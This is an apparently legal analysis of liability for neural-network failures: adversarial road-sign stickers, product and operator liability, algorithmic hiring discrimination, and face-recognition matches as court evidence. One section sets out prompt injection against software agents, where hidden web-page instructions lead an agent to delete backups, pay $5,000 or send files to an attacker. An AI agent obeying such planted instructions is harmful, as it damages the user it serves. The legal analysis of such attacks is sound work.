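The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a simpler rule, in Article 13. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer would therefore owe the cyclist the whole amount and could try to recover some of it from the attacker under national law. The 1985 law, which covers older cars, has the same rule.

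Article 13 applies only if the car was defective and the defect contributed to the injury. A successful attack doesn't prove a defect, so the parties argue about foreseeability earlier, when the court decides how much safety people could expect. Once the cyclist has proved the defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that the attacker was far more to blame.

The court may still lower or refuse compensation if the cyclist's own mistakes, such as riding at night without lights, contributed to the collision.

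### The vehicle's operator

A person who was supposed to be supervising the car would have a weak defence, because the sign was still readable and an attentive driver would have braked. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to supervise, so the cyclist would have to seek compensation from the company that runs the service. In most US states, the cyclist would have to show that the company was careless, for example that it kept using a junction where its cars had already misread the sign.

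Some European countries make compensation less dependent on fault. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries it causes in operation, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper might argue that sabotage qualifies, but the exception is narrow. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer must pay even if the vehicle was only a partial cause, and can then pursue whoever else was responsible.

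According to the EU Directive's preamble, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. But the owner's failure does not excuse the manufacturer from liability for a defect that the car already had when it went on sale.

### The road authority

The authority did not put the sticker there, so its liability depends mainly on whether it left the sticker in place for too long. In California, for example, a public body can be liable for a dangerous condition on its property if it knew or should have known about the condition early enough to act. An authority that learned of the sticker an hour before the crash would probably escape liability.

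A report that a sign has "some stickers on it" may not be enough either, because the authority could reasonably think a readable sign is safe. That argument would be weaker if a carmaker had warned the authority that cars were misreading that sign. The 2023 edition of the US federal manual on traffic signs includes a part on automated vehicles, so authorities can hardly claim that only human drivers use their signs.

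English law gives the cyclist less protection. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council was not liable to a driver for failing to maintain a "SLOW" marking on the road before a dangerous crest.

### If the sticker was a joke

A student who put a cartoon sticker on a road sign for fun, with no idea that a car might misread it, could not be guilty of the CFAA's damage offence, which requires intentional damage. The student would also not be guilty of the British computer offence if they never thought about computers, since even recklessness requires some awareness of the risk.

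Defacing the sign would still be an offence in many US states. The student could also be liable to the cyclist for negligence, because a stop sign protects people and a reasonable person would not tamper with it. But a small sticker that hides nothing is less obviously dangerous than one that covers the lettering, so the student has a better defence than the attacker.

The manufacturer is in a weaker position if ordinary stickers, rather than computed patterns, cause the error. Ordinary stickers are much more foreseeable, so a US court would be less likely to find that the vandalism was a superseding cause. A claimant could also more easily show that the car was defective, since the public can reasonably expect a self-driving car to cope with a common kind of vandalism.

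### If it was a researcher's test

A researcher with a good motive still needs permission to alter a public sign. If the researcher left the pattern on an open road and the cyclist was hurt, the researcher would face much the same civil claim as the attacker. Testing a privately owned sign on a closed track avoids the sign-tampering offence and most of the danger. Researchers who use their own car also have a strong argument that they authorised any effect on its computer.

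The CFAA has no exemption for research, as Calo and colleagues point out, whereas US copyright law has one for encryption research. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a Justice Department policy of May 2022 that directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. The policy requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming the public, and leaving an altered sign unattended would not meet that requirement.

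This protection is limited. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, stress that the department could change its policy at any time and that companies can still threaten to sue. *Van Buren* reduced the risk for some kinds of research, but according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, researchers have begun to face claims for breach of contract instead. In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of service mainly deter researchers, who read them, because criminals don't care what the terms say. EU law is somewhat more protective, since the preamble to Directive 2013/40/EU excludes testing that the system's owner has commissioned.

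### If the target was a software agent

In the last variation, the attacker hides an instruction on a web page and a user's software agent obeys it. *Ignore Prior Instructions* (Khanna, 2026) mentions real examples of instructions to delete backups or make a $5,000 payment. Traffic law and the road authority are no longer relevant because there is no road sign and usually no injured cyclist. Computer-crime law becomes more important, and the case for applying it is stronger.

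Khanna doubts that the CFAA covers such attacks. The attacker does not bypass any access restriction, because the agent already has permission to read the page and use the user's files. Khanna also finds it unclear whether ordinary language counts as a program, information, code or command. This second doubt seems overstated, since a sentence sent over the internet is "information" on any normal reading. If the agent deletes the backups, the data are no longer available, which the Act counts as damage.

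The law is less clear when the agent sends the user's files to the attacker. The attacker had no right to the files and used the agent's permission to get them, much as a thief might trick a caretaker into opening a door. But Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, explain that language models process trusted instructions and outside content in a single stream with no enforced boundary, so a court may struggle to identify what barrier the attacker bypassed. Albert and colleagues think there is a reasonable case that such attacks violate the Act, but accept that courts could read it more narrowly. The law professor Ido Kilovaty argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system in this way is a cybercrime.

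Fraud law may be simpler where the attacker wanted money. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no person reads them.

If a defective agent deletes a user's family photographs, Article 13 still prevents its developer from blaming the attacker. But the Directive does not cover lost business files or a $5,000 payment on its own, so the user would need to claim for those in contract or negligence. Khanna proposes a legal duty for companies that deploy agents to take reasonable precautions against hidden instructions, much as US regulators already expect websites to guard against well-known ways of injecting commands into a database.

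## When biased errors are unlawful discrimination

Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased network usually has no injury that product liability law covers, so they have to rely on discrimination law. That law protects only certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, and applies only to certain activities, such as employment, education and public services. People who live in the countryside, for example, normally have no claim just because a network makes more errors for them.

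### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU and UK law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A recruitment program that subtracts points from every woman's score discriminates directly. A good business reason is usually no defence, although employers can sometimes justify treating people differently because of age. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment may exclude more women than men, because more women take time off to care for children. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

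The US counterparts are disparate treatment, which generally requires proof of intent, and disparate impact, which does not. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse the company, which could not show that either requirement measured the ability to do the job. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In age cases, the employer needs to show only a reasonable factor other than age.

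Most disputes about neural networks concern indirect discrimination, because few developers deliberately give a network an applicant's race. Leaving race out does not prevent a disparate impact, since an applicant's college or postcode may reveal it.

### Why unequal error rates don't decide a case

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 people in each group are suitable for the job. The tool selects 300 people from each group. All the selected men are suitable, but only 150 of the selected women are, so the tool rejects half the suitable women and none of the suitable men. A US disparate-impact claim would be difficult because courts usually compare selection rates, which are 30% for both groups. A European court might be more willing to treat suitable women's higher risk of rejection as a disadvantage, but the employer could still try to justify it.

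A tool with equal error rates can also break the law. Suppose past managers rated 50% of one group and 20% of another as suitable. If the tool rejects 20% of the people rated suitable and selects 20% of those rated unsuitable in each group, it selects 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. If the managers underrated the second group, the equal error rates show only that the tool reproduces their judgements equally well for both groups.

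### The four-fifths guideline

Under a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8. The tool would have to select at least 24% of Black applicants to meet the threshold.

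A ratio of 0.67 warrants scrutiny but doesn't settle liability, partly because small samples vary a lot by chance. The table gives the difference between the selection rates in standard errors, which measure how much chance variation to expect. US courts often treat a difference of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Difference in standard errors |
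|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 60% and 50% | 0.83 | 14.2 |

The first employer fails the guideline, but its figures are very weak evidence of discrimination. The third passes, but the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, so an applicant could still try to prove a disparate impact. Even the second employer could win by showing that its tool measures something the job requires. EU and UK law have no equivalent numerical guideline.

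### Bridges and the unchecked software

A public authority can break equality law even if no one proves that its software is biased. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras and software at public events to compare passers-by with watchlists, typically of 400 to 800 people. The police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that the cameras had captured him twice in Cardiff. One of his complaints was that the force had never checked the software for racial or sex bias.

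The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. The alerts were false for 82% of the women flagged and 66% of the men, but many of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlist with very ordinary features. The officer classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as "white north European", compared with 98% in the correct ones, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

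The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because nobody knew who had walked past without causing an alert. The system deleted those faces immediately to protect privacy. By the officer's figures, about three of the false alerts were for people he did not class as white. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, including 1,500 he would not have classed as white, the rate of false alerts would have been almost the same for both groups. If there had been only 300 such people, their rate would have been about five times as high as everyone else's.

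The evidence about the training data was also inconclusive. A witness for the manufacturer said that it contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist testifying for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide which witness was right, but held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies may affect protected groups. The force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and having officers review each match was no substitute because people also misidentify faces.

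Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds, but the only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The judgment does not establish that the software was biased, and the equality duty does not apply to ordinary private companies.

### Pocornie and the presumption of discrimination

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic using Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the program sometimes failed to find her face and ejected her from the exam, with messages such as "room too dark". The university blamed an unstable internet connection. The company said an external investigation had found nothing wrong with its software.

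Under EU equality law, a claimant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination creates a presumption of discrimination, which the other side must rebut. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Pocornie had established such facts. It relied partly on research showing that face-recognition software generally works less well for people with dark skin. DUB, Utrecht University's news site, reported that Proctorio's investigation was not public and that VU Amsterdam had supplied no average login times for other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to rebut the presumption.

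In October 2023, the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Erasmus Magazine mentions her glasses as another possible cause of the problems. The Institute also did not fault the university for failing to have the software checked beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic. But it found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, which it left unaddressed for seven months, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

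The Institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot award damages. Its final ruling concerned one student's exams, so it does not show that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. A program could fail more often for dark-skinned students in general even if a bad connection caused the failures in a particular student's exam.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case concerns Workday, a company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the software learned from biased data, including data on employers' existing staff. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match on a scale that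 includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

The first issue was whether a software company can be liable for decisions about its customers' job applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. According to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors could not be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination,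 because the employers would not know about it.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action for people aged 40 and over whose applications since September 2020 had been denied a recommendation. Workday suggested that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The ruling only allows the claimants to notify others, who can then choose to join.

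Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). An appeals court could still reverse her March ruling.

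In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law as well, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a cancer survivor to argue that the tools use signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability.

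None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact. Mobley's rejections are weak evidence, because if each application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who made 100 applications would fail every time. The claimants need data comparing older with younger applicants, which they have struggled to get. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 2026 ruling that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had said that the claimants should ask Workday for the customers' applicant data, but Workday did not have to hand that over either, because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand.

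The claimants' lawyers were partly responsible for the lack of evidence. In January 2026, Lin criticised them for not subpoenaing any of Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list three months earlier. The May ruling did give them Workday's reports on its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools for its hiring. The ruling also confirmed that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of disparate impact, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

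### Can a deployer blame secret training data?

An employer or police force might argue as follows:

1. Nobody is responsible for a bias they could not have discovered.
2. A deployer can discover bias only by inspecting the training data.
3. The vendor keeps the training data secret.
4. The deployer is therefore not responsible.

The first premise does not fit the law of indirect discrimination, which doesn't depend on what the deployer knew. Lin also said in 2024 that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. Secrecy can count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women showed they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory.

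The second premise is false because a deployer can examine a system's outputs. An employer can compare selection rates among its own applicants, and a police force can commission a test with volunteers. The judges in Bridges accepted that the manufacturer might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the force still had a duty to obtain information itself or through independent verification. Inspecting the training data would not have been enough, because networks trained on equal numbers of examples from each group can still have unequal error rates.

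The third premise is often true, and sometimes the vendor can't inspect the data either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes recruitment systems built on a language model from another company, which may not disclose how the model works. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of the finished system is still responsible for its compliance.

The best support for a deployer that didn't know about the bias is the Dutch Institute's decision not to fault VU Amsterdam for relying on Proctorio. But that decision depended on the pandemic, and the university still had to rebut the presumption of discrimination. Ignorance can also reduce what a deployer has to pay. Under Title VII, for example, punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

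### When the correction is itself discrimination

In the United States, Title VII has prohibited employers since 1991 from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer whose tool has a selection ratio of 0.67 therefore may not lower the passing score for just the disadvantaged group.

Discarding the results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer might conclude that it risks a lawsuit whether it corrects a biased tool or leaves it alone.

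One reply is that the same judgment allows an employer to consider, before anyone takes a test, how to design it to be fair to all groups. Comparing error rates between groups also gives no applicant an advantage. If the developer then finds that managers' ratings are a poor proxy for ability and replaces them with a better measure, the new tool applies the same rule to everyone. A rejected applicant could still object that the developer made the change because of race, but that claim is harder to win than a challenge to separate passing scores.

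US courts have not settled whether it is disparate treatment to use group labels in training but not when the network assesses applicants, as methods such as group DRO do.

European law gives employers somewhat more freedom to help disadvantaged groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that allowed exceptions for individual men. A lower passing score for every member of a group would be hard to defend under either decision, because it would favour some people with weaker scores and ignore individual circumstances.

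### The US federal retreat and state rules

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programmes that receive its funding.

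An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so private claimants can still sue for disparate impact. But they must now sue without help from an agency that can demand an employer's records, which makes their claims harder to prove when the employer and the vendor hold the evidence.

Colorado has also scaled back its rules. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After delays and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the law requires documentation and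 disclosure, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Other states have kept or added stricter rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules of October 2025 apply its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, which should make disparities easier to prove. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit of selection rates by sex and ethnicity, but sets no minimum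 ratio between groups' rates. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and still comply with the audit law, but an applicant could use that figure as evidence of disparate impact.

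## The outputs of neural networks as evidence in court

Statistics about a network's errors can help to prove discrimination. A party may also offer a network's output itself as evidence, such as a face match that supposedly identifies a robber. The court must then decide whether it may consider the output (admissibility) and, if so, how far to rely on it.

### Authenticity, validity, reliability and weight

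In the earlier example, a hospital offers its X-ray classifier's output to show that no tumour was visible. The output is authentic if this classifier produced it from this patient's scan. The classifier is valid if it measures signs of a tumour rather than, for example, the type of bed in the picture. It is reliable, in the scientific sense, if it gives consistent results. A classifier that always responds to the bed could therefore be reliable without being valid. Weight is how much the output should count alongside the other evidence, such as a radiologist's opinion.

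US judges use "reliability" more broadly than scientists do. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court acknowledged that scientists distinguish reliability from validity, but said that the reliability of scientific evidence in court depends on its validity.

The thresholds also differ. To authenticate an item in a US federal court, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. To get expert evidence admitted, the party must persuade the judge that the evidence is more likely than not reliable. A printout can therefore be authentic but inadmissible. Many continental European courts have few rules that exclude evidence, so parties there mostly dispute how much weight it should carry.

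### Rule 702 and outputs without an expert

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert witness must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Under *Daubert*, judges may also ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A radiologist who relied on the classifier would have to answer such questions, and high accuracy on images from a scanner other than the one used in the case would do little to show that the method was reliably applied to that case.

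The rule may not apply if no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and has no idea how it works. A party can also submit some computer records with a written certificate instead of a witness, but the certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. The rule against hearsay keeps out many second-hand statements because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. It probably does not help either, since nobody can cross-examine a network.

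### Proposed Rule 707

The committee that Furman, a federal judge, chairs published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). It then discussed a redraft on 7 May 2026, which makes four main changes:

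1. It covers "artificial intelligence", because most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad.
2. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output.
3. It lets a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests.
4. It requires the party offering the output to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft's explanatory note addresses dataset bias. A judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case well enough, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the output, but the party offering it may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show a low error rate. A deep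 network's output could therefore be admissible even though no one can fully explain how the network works.

Some commentators called the rule premature because there was no problem yet to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI outputs without experts, especially in criminal cases. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objected that the original text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The redraft partly answers this by normally requiring an expert. A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for machines instead of borrowing the vocabulary of human expertise. The drawback, according to Furman, is that the same output would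 then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group of companies and defence lawyers, raises a further objection in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. LCJ asks whether, once a judge has admitted an output, anyone can properly test it at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The note responds that judges should consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes, but a warning is a weak substitute for questioning someone about the mistakes of this particular machine.

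The committee decided in May not to put the redraft out for public comment yet. It wanted experts in technology and law to examine the text first, and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the decision meant that no version of the rule would take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until there is a new rule, a judge who doubts an output has to rely on the existing ones, for example by excluding evidence that is more misleading than informative.

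### The UK presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that section in 1999 and the older common-law presumption took its place.

The Post Office scandal showed the danger of the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because of shortfalls reported by a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The defendants had to point to evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records that could have revealed one. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for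 views on reforming the presumption, but no replacement appears to have taken effect.

The presumption is even less suitable for neural networks. Horizon produced false shortfalls because it had bugs, but a face-recognition network can run exactly as its developers intended and still match the wrong person. A court that presumes the software was working still needs to know how often working software makes this kind of error.

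### Why a face match is a lead

Suppose police compare a picture of a robber with a database of 10 million photographs, each of a different person. The software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is about 1 in 22,000. If the robber is in the database and the software also finds them, there are about 11 matches, and without other evidence each has about a 9% chance of being the robber. If the robber isn't in the database, every match is false. A match therefore gives investigators a lead but doesn't identify the robber.

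"One in a million" is the chance that the software would match a particular innocent person, but a jury may take it as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Police had the software check 10 million people, so it could be expected to match about ten innocent people. Displaying only the best match does not solve this problem, because the highest-scoring person may simply be the innocent person who looks most like the robber.

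Other evidence can turn a lead into a strong case. Suppose police also find a shoe print that fits the robber and only 1 in 100 innocent people. If it fits one of the 11 people matched, the odds that this person is the robber go from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 91%. This calculation assumes that the shoe print is independent of the match. A witness who picks the same person from a set of photographs adds much less, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the robber.

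The average error rate can mislead the court if the rate differs between groups. Suppose one group accounts for 5% of searches, and the false-match rate in those searches is ten in a million. If the overall average is one in a million, the rate in the other searches is about 0.53 in a million. The table again assumes that the robber is in the database and that the software finds them.

| Searches | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is the robber | Chance with the shoe print |
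|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all searches | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| Group with the higher rate | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 5.3 | 16% | 95% |

The average rate is correct for all the searches together, but not for either kind of search alone. It suggests a strong case against a defendant from the first group, but using that group's rate, the match and the shoe print together would not meet even the civil standard of proof. The first group's rate is about 19 times the rate for everyone else, and NIST has measured larger gaps between groups for some algorithms. A court therefore needs the rate for people like the defendant, measured with photographs of similar quality and a database of the same size.

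### Osorio v. Kilmer

A court often first considers a match when police ask for an arrest warrant. In the United States, the police must show probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed a crime. This is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Police had arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion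 by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

Meredith has not found that Kilmer did anything wrong, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage, a court normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, a defence that protects US officials unless they violated a clearly established right. He may be able to raise it again once there is evidence.

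The ruling is consistent with existing police guidance. According to the complaint, Kilmer's department treats face recognition only as a source of leads. Under a model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. The ruling concerns arrests rather than admissibility at trial, but if a match alone cannot justify an arrest, it clearly cannot support a conviction either.

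A lawsuit over an arrest that followed a face search is harder to win if police also had other evidence. Porcha Woodruff sued a Detroit detective over such an arrest, for a carjacking, but the victim had also picked out her photograph. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective without a trial (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). The outcome of such cases can depend on whether courts treat a witness's choice as independent of the search.

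Judges can also exclude evidence that a face recognition match led police to find. In an Ohio murder case described in ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), surveillance footage of the killing was too unclear for police to identify anyone, so they ran a face search on footage, recorded days later, of a man they thought resembled the killer. The search returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to ACLU of Ohio, but police did not tell the judge who issued a search warrant that they had used face recognition. The trial judge excluded what police found in the suspect's home, and prosecutors appealed.

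### Bias, a poor picture or poor police work?

A wrongful arrest after a face match does not show that dataset bias caused the error. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years, but the count alone is not evidence of what caused them. An algorithm with identical error rates for every group would still return false matches from a large database, and a blurred picture can produce more. Police then decide whether to check the match before making an arrest.

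Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to bank fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee at the time. She alleges that the police should not have had her arrested, and ID Tech reported in November 2026 that Fargo was facing a lawsuit over such an arrest. How far the software was responsible remains in dispute. A detective had also looked at her driving licence and social-media pictures and concluded that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's. If the detective should have noticed a difference or checked where she was, the arrest was partly a failure of police work. These facts do not show whether the software makes more errors for people like her.

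The allegations are more detailed in the lawsuit of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. Police arrested him for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out:

- the low quality of the picture that police searched with;
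- a search of number-plate records that gave no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area;
- physical features that distinguished him from the suspect;
- his firm denial.

The complaint also points out that someone living in Fort Myers could hardly be a "regular" at that restaurant.

Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that on 30 November 2026 Dillon's lawyers asked to add an allegation that other face searches had contradicted the match. If true, this is important evidence about the match's reliability, because different searches for the same suspect apparently returned different people. The number-plate search is weaker evidence, because cameras do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in another vehicle. The judge needed to know about both to assess the officer's case. The 93% in Torpey's headline should not have reassured anyone,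 because a match score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

A false match can have several plausible causes. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his case alleges that the facial recognition software was particularly unreliable for Black people, and also that the picture was grainy and badly lit and the suspect was not facing the camera. It quotes James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, who estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. His estimate, which did not come from a test, is close to the 91% of matches that are false in the average search above. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or put them in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

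To show that bias contributed to an error, a claimant would need the software's error rates for different groups on pictures of similar quality. A higher rate for one group would make bias a more likely cause of the error but would not prove that bias caused it.

### What the defence is allowed to see

A defendant can't challenge an error rate that the prosecution does not disclose. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police investigating a robbery found no match in a facial recognition search in their own state, so they turned to the New York Police Department, whose software suggested Francisco Arteaga. Witnesses then picked him out from photographs. The prosecution planned to rely on the witnesses, not the match, and the trial judge refused to order disclosure of details about the software.

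A New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision and held that Arteaga was entitled to information about the software and the database, including error rates, the original picture and any edits to it, and the other candidates the search had returned. The information was relevant even if jurors never heard about the match, because the search had led police to Arteaga and so to the photographs that the witnesses saw. An edited picture could explain a false match even if the network had no bias. The other candidates might include someone who resembled the robber just as closely.

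The decision binds trial courts only in New Jersey. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against a man convicted of selling drugs who had not received the other photographs from a face search. He could not show that any of them resembled the seller, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. The New Jersey approach is fairer because it does not require defendants to know what is in evidence that only the police hold.

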